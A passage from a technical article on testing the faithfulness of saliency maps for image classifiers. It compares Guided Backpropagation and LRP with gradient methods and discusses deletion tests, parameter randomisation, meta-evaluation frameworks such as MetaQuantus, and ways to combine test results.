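The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, so they all point somewhat in the direction of y. Their sideways parts cancel out on average, and what remains points along y itself. In the gradient, each filter also gets a random weight vᵢ that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights, so nothing cancels. If all the weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, its sum is about

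N · (s² / 2π) · y / ‖y‖

This is the patch itself, rescaled. Put together, the patches give back the image, and the result is the same for every class.

The recovery works because each filter covers only a small patch of the image. When filters cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network needs many more neurons because each one takes the whole image as input. Even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

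The filters of a trained network no longer point in all directions, so patches that activate none of them drop out of the map, starting with those that contain no edges. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as a partial recovery, in which the convolutional layers determine what remains. Their explanation of why the class still doesn't matter is weaker. They show that two neurons in the first dense layer of VGG-16 have similar distributions of weights, and infer that backpropagating from either would produce nearly the same map, but two neurons can have the same distribution of weights and still respond to different things.

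Their experiments support the conclusion more directly. They altered a picture of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The Guided Backpropagation map also barely changed when they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the dense layers. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made that map blurry.

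So Guided Backpropagation does depend on learned weights, mainly those in the early layers. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps stayed the same however many layers they randomised, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomised. The method still fails the test for the later layers, which turn the network's features into a decision.

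### Why the later layers lose their influence in LRP

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in the z⁺ rule of LRP, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix Z with no negative entries. For a network with n layers, the map is

Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ v

where v selects the class to explain. Multiplying many such matrices together makes the choice of v almost irrelevant.

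For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. Each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. We can start with all the relevance on class A or all of it on class B:

| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
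| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |

After three layers, the explanations of two different classes are nearly the same. Each step adds positive multiples of the matrix's columns, so the result always lies between those columns. Repeating this keeps shrinking the range of possible directions.

In the limit, the product has rank one, which means that it can be written as cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by v gives

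(cγᵀ)v = c(γᵀv)

The number in brackets depends on the class, but the direction is always c. The later layers can change only the overall size of the scores, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

Negative entries can prevent this. A matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees, so two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular through any number of such layers.

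The theorem describes an infinite product and excludes some cases, such as matrices that approach a matrix with a column of zeros. Convolutional layers also converge more slowly than dense ones, because each filter mixes only neighbouring positions. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect in real networks. They replaced the relevance at the last layer with two random vectors, passed both back to the input and compared the results. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods with modified backpropagation rules. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the z rule of LRP. Convergence was also weaker on VGG-16 for an LRP setting that weights negative contributions heavily.

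| Method | What it passes back | Do later layers affect the map's pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | Positive contributions only | Hardly |
| LRP with the αβ rule, at its usual settings | Positive contributions, and negative ones with less weight | Hardly |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative signals removed at each ReLU | Hardly |
| LRP with the z rule | Positive and negative contributions | Yes |
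| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative contributions, which can affect each other | Yes |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | The ordinary gradient | Yes |
| Grad-CAM, LIME | No modified backpropagation | Yes |

In networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP's z rule gives the same map as gradient times input. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "LRP" alone whether a paper's method has this problem. DeepLIFT's maps converged too when Sixt and colleagues stopped its positive and negative scores from affecting each other, which shows how much the negative contributions matter.

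Mixed versions of LRP are harder to judge. A common one uses the z rule in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps changed under randomisation, but they looked like the same picture brightened in some places and darkened in others. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the mixture didn't solve the problem.

### The case for these methods

Binder and colleagues accept that maps should depend on a classifier's parameters, but not that a method is better if its map changes more when those parameters are randomized. A network with random upper layers keeps part of its original computation, so a low-noise map that describes it correctly should resemble the original map. A method could get a better score by leaving out the part of the computation that hasn't changed.

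They also identify a constraint on the signs of the relevance values. If the class score is positive, the network uses ReLUs without positive biases, and the relevance at each layer adds up to the score, then positive relevance outweighs negative relevance at every layer, whether the weights are trained or random. Two maps produced under these conditions will tend to agree in sign over much of the image, even if the networks have little in common.

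Binder and colleagues also doubt that a map's behaviour on a network with random upper layers tells users anything practical. A doctor uses one trained network and wants to know which parts of a scan affect its output. The deletion test examines that network, although with altered scans, whereas nobody would use a network with random upper layers.

This is a good argument against ranking methods by SSIM, especially for ResNets, which have skip connections. But it doesn't explain why a map would stay nearly identical. In the three-feature example, the correct map kept an average rank correlation of 0.81 when the upper weights were random, which is high but still leaves room for the map to change. VGG-16 has no skip connections, and its Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed when all the dense layers were random.

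The results of Sixt and colleagues also don't settle the question for every LRP variant in the comparison. In one variant, each neuron's own inputs determine how much negative relevance it passes back, so the matrices contain negative entries and the rank-one theorem doesn't apply. But the αβ rule converged in practice despite its negative entries, so this variant is worth measuring too.

### An explanation that covers both results

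Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that one mechanism explains both the good deletion scores and the failure under randomisation. Guided Backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and some related methods all remove negative terms during the backward pass. Each layer's relevance then comes to resemble that layer's activations, which brings the relevance of the layer below closer to its own activations, and so on down to the image. This also happens with random weights, so randomising the parameters changes the map little. The highlighted pixels are those that activate many neurons, so removing them disturbs the output.

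Zheng and colleagues tested this account against both earlier explanations. If later layers never mattered, changing them should have no effect on the map. They set most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer. The maps lost much of their content, which didn't happen with random weights. The maps can therefore respond to the upper layers, but this result doesn't clearly refute the rank-one theorem, because setting weights to zero can produce the zero columns that the theorem excludes.

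They also tested whether strong activations keep the maps stable, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. They started the backward pass from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from the weakest 10% of those above zero. For the higher layers, the two maps were almost the same, so strong activations can't be the main reason these maps stay stable. The result also supports the critics, because a map that is the same for two separate groups of neurons gives little information about what either group contributed.

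If this account is right, a saliency map can score well on deletion and still fail the randomisation test. The map shows which parts of the image activate the network, and the prediction often depends on those parts. But it doesn't show why the network predicted one class rather than another.

### Check the map for a different class

The simplest check is to compute a map for a different class, using the same trained network and image. This avoids the defenders' main objection, because there is no half-randomised network to interpret.

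Sixt and colleagues ran the check on 200 photographs, comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that had converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the z⁺ rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) uses the same comparison as a formal score in climate science, for a network that predicts the decade from a temperature map.

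Images that contain objects from both classes are best. If the picture contains only a cat, a faithful map for "spaniel" may also highlight the cat, because the cat is evidence against a spaniel. Most ImageNet photographs are labelled with a single class, which Sixt and colleagues think is one reason the problem went unnoticed for so long.

Noise can produce a false pass here too. To control for this, the tester can add slight noise to the image, recompute the map for the same class and measure how much the map changes. Changing the class should change the map more than the added noise does.

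The tester can then run the deletion test on the map for the wrong class. If removing the patches highlighted for "spaniel" lowers the "cat" score as fast as removing those highlighted for "cat", the good deletion score doesn't depend on explaining the right class. This may not matter for some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

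### Put an edge detector through the deletion test

Running the deletion test on an edge detector's output shows how much of a deletion score could come from image structure alone. Suppose the area under the deletion curve is 0.50 when patches are removed in random order, 0.33 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 with an edge detector. The edge detector would then achieve 0.15 of Guided Backpropagation's 0.17 improvement over random order without using the classifier.

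Hooker and colleagues used a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, for this purpose, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* uses a squared version. Without squaring, a filter that gives signed values would rank a change from dark to light first and a change from light to dark last. The tester should average the edge scores over the same patches as the saliency map's scores.

This control would have been especially useful in the comparison by Binder and colleagues, which covered only gradient methods, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. Blurring removes a lot of detail from a patch full of edges but almost none from a patch of clear sky, so a test with blurred patches favours any map that highlights edges, whatever the classifier uses. If a method's lead disappears when the tester fills the patches with the mean colour instead, the blur probably explains part of the lead.

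Neither tying with the edge detector nor beating it settles whether a map is faithful. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector but leave out some of the background, which the trained convolutional layers filter out. Leaving out the background could improve the deletion score even if the later layers contribute nothing to the map.

A map from a network with trained convolutional layers and random dense layers is a closer control. The tester scores this map by running the deletion test on the fully trained network. For Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16, this map is almost the same as the one from the fully trained network, so the two should get almost the same deletion score. The tester could not then use that score to tell whether the method had captured how the dense layers use the features.

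### Record the output at each randomisation step

The defence of a stable map depends on the network having kept much of its behaviour. The tester can check this by saving all the class scores at each step and correlating them with the original ones, as Binder and colleagues did for single layers of a ResNet-34. A stable map may be correct if the scores remain highly correlated, but the defence is much weaker if the correlation has fallen to zero and the map is still nearly identical.

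A map that stays the same after the network's parameters are randomised might still be faithful, because a network can give new outputs while relying on the same parts of the image. To check, the tester can run the deletion test on the randomised network using the trained network's map. Removing a patch may raise or lower the randomised network's score for a class, so it makes more sense to measure how far all the class scores move. If the map finds influential patches much better than a random order does, it had some reason to stay the same. If removing any patch has about the same effect, a faithful map should have become nearly uniform.

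Binder and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by ignoring features that the intact lower layers don't respond to. In the three-feature example, leaving out x₃, which the lower layer drops, reduces the correct map's average rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.25. For a ResNet, they suggest leaving out the part of the map that comes through the skip connection. Both corrections depend on the architecture, and the second requires a method, such as LRP, that can separate that part from the rest of the map.

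## Checking the tests on classifiers whose evidence is known

Knowing how often each test is right would help when an input perturbation test and a parameter randomisation test disagree about a saliency method. The three-feature classifier made it easy to check a test because its correct map follows from its weights. For larger networks, researchers can build a task where they know which parts of the input hold the evidence, and see whether a test favours maps that mark those parts. They can also spoil a map by replacing its scores with random numbers or by reversing their order, as *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) does. A good test should give the spoiled map a worse score.

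### Two objects in one image

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used known evidence to question the finding that Guided Backpropagation fails parameter randomisation while the gradient passes. They suspected that the choice of images affected the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mostly to the digit, and the two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method were faithful to both networks. The same could happen with the many ImageNet photographs that show a single object in the centre.

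They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that an untrained one responds to:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a digit with a probability of 50%, and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another learned to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
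- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image contained one photograph from a group of five classes that included espresso, and one from a group that included baboons, in random positions. A pretrained ResNet-18 learned to name only the object from the espresso group. It reached an accuracy of about 77%, where guessing would give 20%.

For each task, they compared the trained network's maps with those of a randomly initialised network of the same architecture. For the photographs, they also included the pretrained ResNet-18 without the extra training.

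Guided Backpropagation passed on all three tasks, and the gradient passed on the two tasks with two objects. The digit classifier's maps highlighted the digit, the shape classifier's maps highlighted the shape, and both differed visibly from the random network's maps. For a picture of an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while the other two networks' maps covered both. Yona and Greenfeld judged these example maps by eye, without a similarity measure. Still, the maps show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

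### Is the modified check too easy?

Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Their remedy is to average the change in the map over several tasks:

effect(x) = Σ [E(fₜ, x) − E(f′, x)] · P(t | x), summed over the tasks t

Here fₜ is the network trained on task t, f′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. A method passes if the effect isn't zero.

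In the half-digit experiment, the two tasks are ordinary digit recognition and telling whole digits from half digits, and each is equally likely. A whole digit is twice as likely to come from digit recognition, since the other task cuts half of its digits, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the Guided Backpropagation map doesn't change for digit recognition but changes by D for the other task, the effect is D/3 and the method passes. A method can therefore pass even if training changes its maps on only one of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the check may be too weak to separate the methods in use.

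The experiments also don't rule out the most serious objection to Guided Backpropagation, that the later layers hardly affect its maps. A trained network and a fully random one differ in their early layers too. If training had made the early layers respond less to the baboon, Guided Backpropagation could leave out the baboon without using the later layers.

A stricter version would keep one set of convolutional layers fixed and train two sets of dense layers on top, one to classify the digit and one to classify the shape. A faithful method should highlight different objects for the two classifiers. Guided Backpropagation would probably highlight much the same pixels for both, judging by its behaviour on VGG-16.

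### Known regions are not a complete answer key

Yona and Greenfeld say they know the correct maps because a network can reach high accuracy only by using one object and not the other. This is mostly right for the digits with shapes, since the digit doesn't indicate which shape they added. But the network may need only part of the shape, such as a corner that distinguishes a rectangle from a circle. And if they added no shape, the evidence is the absence of one, and it isn't clear where a map should show that.

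In the pairs of photographs, a network could also use the irrelevant object to classify the image. If it detects a baboon on one side, it can use the baboon as evidence that the other side determines the label. A faithful map might then highlight the baboon as well as the espresso, and a tester who counted only the espresso as evidence would give the map a lower score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that a trained network can ignore evidence its designers intended it to use. They made images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter, but the network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would leave out the centre, so the map would score worse on a benchmark based on the intended evidence.

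Testers can check for this by replacing the digit with another and leaving the rectangle alone, which should hardly change the shape classifier's output. The new image is as ordinary as the old one, so the test avoids the usual problem of strange replacement values. It shows whether the classifier relies on the digit, but not which part of the rectangle it uses.

### A network with weights set by hand

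Zhang and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of training by choosing the weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, and decides which patch colour covers the most pixels. It recognises colours using a simple construction. For a whole number x, the function

Gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. The difference between Gₙ₋₁(x) and Gₙ(x) is therefore 1 only if x equals n. The network applies such a detector to each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel in a patch matters, and all the pixels of one colour matter equally.

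Because the classifier's evidence is known, saliency maps can be compared with it directly. This comparison showed, for example, how much integrated gradients depends on its baseline. The method passed when the baseline was the background colour, which has a value of 20 in each colour channel, and failed when it was pure black, although a person could hardly tell the two colours apart.

Zhang and colleagues then used the known evidence to check three input perturbation tests. They ranked saliency methods by how well their maps matched this evidence, ranked them again by each test, and computed the rank correlation between the first ranking and each of the others. They did this for two versions of the network. One ignores unknown colours. The other has extra channels that respond to unknown colours and feed into the count through random connections, which imitates a trained network's unpredictable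 response to unfamiliar images.

| Test | Network ignores unknown colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N resembles faithfulness correlation, since it compares the summed scores of groups of features with the effect of removing them.

When responses were unpredictable, insertion's ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. This fits what Picard and colleagues found, that most of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data. In their 2025 study, they still describe both insertion and deletion as unreliable in their current state.

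The tests also gave wrong results when the network ignored unknown colours. Part of the mismatch may arise because the comparison with the answer key uses the sizes of a map's scores, while insertion and deletion use only their order. A network that counts colours is also much simpler than one that recognises animals, so these correlations may not carry over to trained networks.

The main experiments don't include a parameter randomisation test, but hand-set weights would suit one well. A tester could change the weights so that the network counts different colours, and would know the correct map before and after the change. The tester could then check whether a saliency map changed in the right way, not just whether it changed.

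### Do the tests agree with themselves?

Researchers who don't know what evidence a classifier uses can at least check whether a test of its saliency maps gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where a questionnaire must give consistent results to measure what it is meant to measure, though consistency alone doesn't guarantee that it does. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted two of their checks for the same reason.

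On their CIFAR-10 network, the tests ranked saliency methods inconsistently from image to image. The statistic behind that result is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The highest value, 0.48, came from a deletion test that replaced pixels with the mean colour. With random colours, the same test reached only 0.22.

An accurate test can have a low alpha if the best saliency method varies from image to image, because the test's ranking of the methods will vary too. Disagreement between two tests about the same maps is more worrying. Tomsett and colleagues compared the deletion test with a faithfulness correlation that removed one pixel at a time. Depending on the saliency method, the correlation between the two tests' scores across images was between 0.00 and 0.34. Even when two deletion tests differed only in the replacement value, the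 correlations between their scores were just 0.57 to 0.77.

The order of removal could also reverse the ranking. With the mean colour as the replacement value, gradient times input was the best method when they removed the most relevant pixels first, and the worst when they removed the least relevant first. They suggest two reasons:

- Replacing pixels in a flat area with the mean colour removes little information. This favours maps that give flat areas low scores, as an edge detector does.
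- Gradient times input gives some pixels negative scores, and the least-relevant-first test removes these before anything else. Removing evidence against a class should raise the class score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, the method did better than random.

Tomsett and colleagues published these results in 2019, and they recommend running the same checks on one's own classifier and data.

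### Telling a method's map from random scores

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measure how often a test prefers the better of two maps. They call this diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(test F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

In the three-feature example, the deletion test ranks the correct map above five of the six possible orders and ties it with the sixth, the correct order itself. The test's diagnosticity against random orders is therefore 5/6, or 83%. With many features, such ties are rare and a perfect test would come close to 100%. A random test would get 50%.

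To estimate diagnosticity on real classifiers, one needs pairs of maps in which one is known to be better. Chan and colleagues took one map from an established method (LIME, word omission, the gradient or integrated gradients) and gave the other random scores. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network. They also proved that if each pair is in the right order with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is wrong by less than ε. These are the averages over the datasets:

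| What the test measures | BERT | Convolutional network | Classifier runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the class probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
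| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last result is very poor mainly because most pairs end in a tie, which counts as a failure. Ties are common because the test records only whether the predicted class changes, and removing one word rarely changes it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the test scores random maps higher 90% of the time.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have high diagnosticity and need few runs. Even so, about a quarter of the time these tests did not rank the established method's map above random scores, although the two should be easy to tell apart.

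Some of those failures may be due to the saliency methods. Hooker and colleagues found that several established methods did no better than random on photographs, so ε may not be small. The figures could also be too favorable, because word omission and LIME build their maps by removing words, which is also how these tests judge the maps.

A more demanding comparison would use a wrong map that looks sensible. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do something similar for language models' verbal explanations. They edit a model's knowledge to produce two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. One version might be edited to name Berlin as the capital of France, and the other to name London. Both output "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, and each version's reason is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the other's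 answer.

None of the tests they tried beat 50% by a statistically significant margin for every model and task. The most reliable test did so in five of the eight combinations of model and task. The answers they used to score the tests also have weaknesses. In one of the four tasks, a check suggested that the edits had failed more often than not.

The same idea would work for saliency maps. A map from Yona and Greenfeld's digit classifier is a realistic but incorrect map for their shape classifier, and it is much harder to reject than random scores.

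### Disturbing the inputs and the models

Measuring diagnosticity requires knowing which map is better. Hedström and colleagues designed their 2023 framework, MetaQuantus, to work without that knowledge. It perturbs the image or the network given to a test. The test's score should barely change after a minor perturbation, but should change clearly after a disruptive one, which alters the predicted class.

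| What MetaQuantus disturbs | Minor disturbance | Disruptive disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Adds noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel | Adds noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel |
| Model | Multiplies each weight by random noise centred on 1, with a strength of 0.001 | The same, with a strength of 2.0 |

MetaQuantus perturbs both the inputs and the parameters for every test. It runs a deletion test on noisy images and on a network with noisy weights, and does the same with a parameter randomisation test. When the weights are already noisy, the randomisation test still randomises them as usual.

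The framework computes four numbers between 0 and 1 and averages them:

1. How similar the test's scores are before and after a minor disturbance, measured by the p-value of a statistical test.
2. How many saliency methods keep exactly the same rank after a minor disturbance.
3. How different the scores are after a disruptive disturbance, measured by 1 minus the p-value.
4. How often a disruptive disturbance makes the score worse.

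These are the results, averaged over disturbances of the input and the model:

| Test | ImageNet | Digits | Clothes | Digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Parameter randomisation | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Map for a different class | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

(For deletion on clothes, the paper prints an average of 0.53, but the two results behind it, 0.573 and 0.649, average 0.61.)

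Neither kind of test wins overall. Deletion and parameter randomisation tie on ImageNet, and each is ahead on some of the smaller datasets.

The scores are also less impressive than they look. Hedström and colleagues tried a fake test that always returns the same values, whatever the image, network or map. It scored 1 for both minor disturbances and 0 for both disruptive ones, an average of 0.5. On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation scored slightly lower.

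A total of 1 isn't a realistic target either. If a test involves random choices, its p-values average about 0.5 even when the disturbance has no effect, so the first number can't be expected to exceed 0.5. This limits the total to about 0.875.

### Consistent rankings and correct rankings

The second number is the most useful for someone choosing a saliency method, because it shows whether a test's ranking stays the same after a trivial change. Hedström and colleagues compared three methods on ImageNet, where a third of the ranks would stay the same by chance. With faithfulness correlation, 33% to 34% stayed the same, compared with 71% to 72% for deletion and 95% to 97% for parameter randomisation. On the digits, with six methods and a chance level of 17%, the figures were 19%, 29% to 30% and 65% to 76%, in the same order.

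Parameter randomisation therefore ranked the methods much more consistently than input perturbation did. Part of the difference comes from the settings, because both input perturbation tests filled removed pixels with random values, which can change a ranking even without a disturbance. A consistent ranking may also be wrong, since a randomisation test that always favours the noisiest maps would score very well on consistency.

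MetaQuantus's treatment of disruptive disturbances is more questionable. Under MetaQuantus, a method's score should get worse when noise changes the network's prediction, but a good saliency method should be faithful to the noisy network as well. In the three-feature example, gradient times input gave the correct contributions for both sets of weights. An accurate test should give it a good score both times, but the test would do worse under MetaQuantus as a result. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold.

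In the 2025 study of satellite images by Klotz and colleagues, Efficient MPRT was also somewhat more reliable than the input perturbation tests.

Shanklin and colleagues argued in 2026 that such results leave open the prior question of whether a test measures the right thing, because a test can be reliable without doing so. Their framework makes the choices behind a test explicit, but it covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it can help a tester choose between deletion and sufficiency but not between deletion and parameter randomisation.

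## Combining the two results into one verdict

Someone who has run both kinds of test on several saliency methods still has to choose one method. They can average the results, discard the methods that fail the model perturbation test and rank the rest by an input perturbation test, or replace both tests with a single measure.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A tester runs a deletion test and a parameter randomisation test on three methods. Removing patches in random order gives a deletion area of 0.45.

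| Method (invented) | Deletion area | Map similarity after randomisation | Deletion rank | Randomisation rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A is best at finding patches that matter to the class score, but its maps hardly change when the tester randomises the classifier's parameters. C's maps change almost completely, but they do little better than a random ordering of patches in the deletion test.

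### Averaging

If a lower similarity counts as better, all three methods have an average rank of 2. A map of random numbers, with an area of 0.45 and a similarity of about 0, would rank last on deletion and first on randomisation, so all four would tie with an average rank of 2.5.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods the tester includes. Suppose the tester leaves out the random map and adds a method D, with an area of 0.22 and a similarity of 0.95. D is worse than A on both tests, so nobody would choose it. But adding it pushes B and C down to third and fourth place on deletion, and A now has the best average rank, at 2 against 2.5 for B and C.

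Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but the result then depends on their scales. Low scores are good on both tests, so the tester could average them directly, which gives 0.55 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.225 for C. C has the best average, but a map of random numbers would also get 0.225. The tester could instead divide each method's improvement over random order by random order's score of 0.45, then average the result with one minus the method's similarity. High scores are then good, and B is narrowly the best with 0.55, against 0.53 for C and 0.33 for A. The random map gets 0.50, which is still better than A.

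*Explaining 4.0*, a University of Potsdam report on the project that developed Smooth MPRT, says evaluation measures contradict each other partly because their scales and directions are not comparable. It says one measure often ranks a method such as the gradient best while another ranks it worst.

The main problem with averaging the two results is that it counts every fall in similarity as an improvement, and better scaling wouldn't fix that. Binder and colleagues showed that noise also lowers similarity, so C's similarity of 0.05 doesn't show that it is more faithful than B. Averaging makes more sense within one kind of test, for example over several replacement values.

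### A gate before the ranking

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether it changes the map, which suggests treating it as a pass/fail test. The tester excludes methods whose maps stay too similar after randomisation and ranks the others by deletion area. If a similarity of 0.90 is too high and 0.35 isn't, A is excluded and B ranks first. The difference between 0.35 and 0.05 no longer affects the ranking.

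The result now depends on the threshold:

| Highest similarity allowed | Methods left | Best deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A, B, C | A |
| 0.50 | B, C | B |
| 0.30 | C | C |

The strictest threshold selects a method that barely beats random order. To prevent this, the tester can require the winner to clearly beat both the random control and an edge detector, and choose no method if none does.

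A faithful map should change only as much as the classifier's use of the input changes, so no single threshold suits every randomisation test. The tester should allow more similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation when the randomised classifier's scores still correlate strongly with the original ones.

The tester can also estimate how similar a faithful map should be:

1. Divide the image into patches, remove each one separately and record how far the trained classifier's score for the explained class falls.
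2. Do the same with the randomised classifier.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.
4. Average each saliency map over the same patches, and compute the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation.

In the three-feature example, the lists are (3, 2, 0) and (−1, 4, 2). Their correlation is −0.5, the same as for the correct map. With a grid of 7 × 7 patches, the two lists require 100 runs of the classifier per image, including those on the intact image. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it depends on the replacement value and because removing one patch at a time misses interactions between patches.

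If the tester randomises only the top layers and this reference correlation is 0.85, A's similarity of 0.90 is about right, but C's 0.05 is suspicious because its maps changed far more than the classifier's use of the patches did. If the tester randomises every layer and the reference correlation falls to 0.05, A clearly fails and C's result is expected.

B is harder to judge in the second case. If its maps are multiplied by the input image, a similarity of 0.35 may be no higher than chance, since handwritten digits multiplied by unrelated random numbers reached a similarity of 0.424. The tester could compute this control for B before deciding whether to exclude it.

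The tester should choose the rule for setting the threshold before looking at the deletion scores, since otherwise it is easy to pick a rule that passes a method they already favour. They should also compute each method's similarity with a few different random seeds, and call the result undecided if the similarity is above the threshold with some seeds and below it with others.

A gate can also be too strict for the purpose. If a user only wants to know which patches lower the class score when replaced, method A is the best of the three at finding them. But presenting its maps as an explanation of what the classifier learned would be misleading.

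### One measure for both

A single measure would avoid having to combine two results, but many proposals for unifying the tests cover only one kind of test. *DeepFaith* (2025) brings together ten measures, including infidelity, faithfulness correlation, deletion and insertion, but all ten perturb only the input, not the classifier's parameters. It describes a map that would be optimal on all ten and trains an explainer to approximate it.

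Even for input perturbation, such a map need not exist. The proof in *DeepFaith* assumes that one map can fit the effects of removing every group of features. In the four-feature classifier from Shanklin and colleagues, removing feature 1 or 2 alone causes a larger drop than removing feature 3 or 4 alone. But removing 3 and 4 together causes a 19-point drop, compared with 14 points for 1 and 2 together. A map that scores features 1 and 2 each above features 3 and 4 must also give them a higher sum, so no map can match all these effects.

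*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) applies one idea to the inputs and the parameters. Features and groups of neurons that affect the prediction should also affect the map. The tester masks parts of the network and uses Spearman correlation to compare the effects on the prediction with the effects on the map. The test needs no fixed threshold for how much the map must change, because a group of neurons that hardly affects the prediction should hardly affect the map either.

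We can try a simplified version on the three-feature classifier by setting each weight to zero in turn. The class score falls by 3, 2 and 0. The gradient-times-input map also changes by 3, 2 and 0, so the correlation between the two is 1. The template fails because it doesn't change when any of the weights is set to zero.

The misplaced map, which assigns each contribution to the wrong feature, also changes by 3, 2 and 0. Its correlation is also perfect, because this test compares only the sizes of the changes and ignores where in the map they occur. A deletion test would still be needed to find the bug.

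The parameter version also takes more computation. The supplement to *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* reports 46 seconds for the input version on ResNet-18 and 187 seconds per layer for the parameter version. The two versions produce separate scores, so someone who wants a single verdict still has to combine them.

Hedström and colleagues' 2025 measure, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), compares the distortion of the model with the distortion of the explanation. The more the model's behaviour changes, the more a faithful explanation should change. GEF builds on existing perturbation tests, and Hedström and colleagues want it to replace separate tests for each task. They describe it as free of thresholds.

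The two distortions are difficult to measure. In the three-feature example, altering the weights leaves the class score unchanged, so a tester who looked only at this score would find no distortion of the model. The gradient-times-input map would then seem to have changed too much, although it is correct for both sets of weights. If the tester also switches features on and off, the two classifiers' scores differ by as much as 4, which justifies the change in the map.

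Hedström and colleagues argue that current tests overlook the geometry a model has learned and the non-linear way its outputs and explanations depend on the input. Equal numerical changes can therefore have very different meanings. In a two-class classifier, for example, raising the difference between the raw scores from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the favoured class from 50% to 73%, while raising the difference from 20 to 21 hardly changes the probability.

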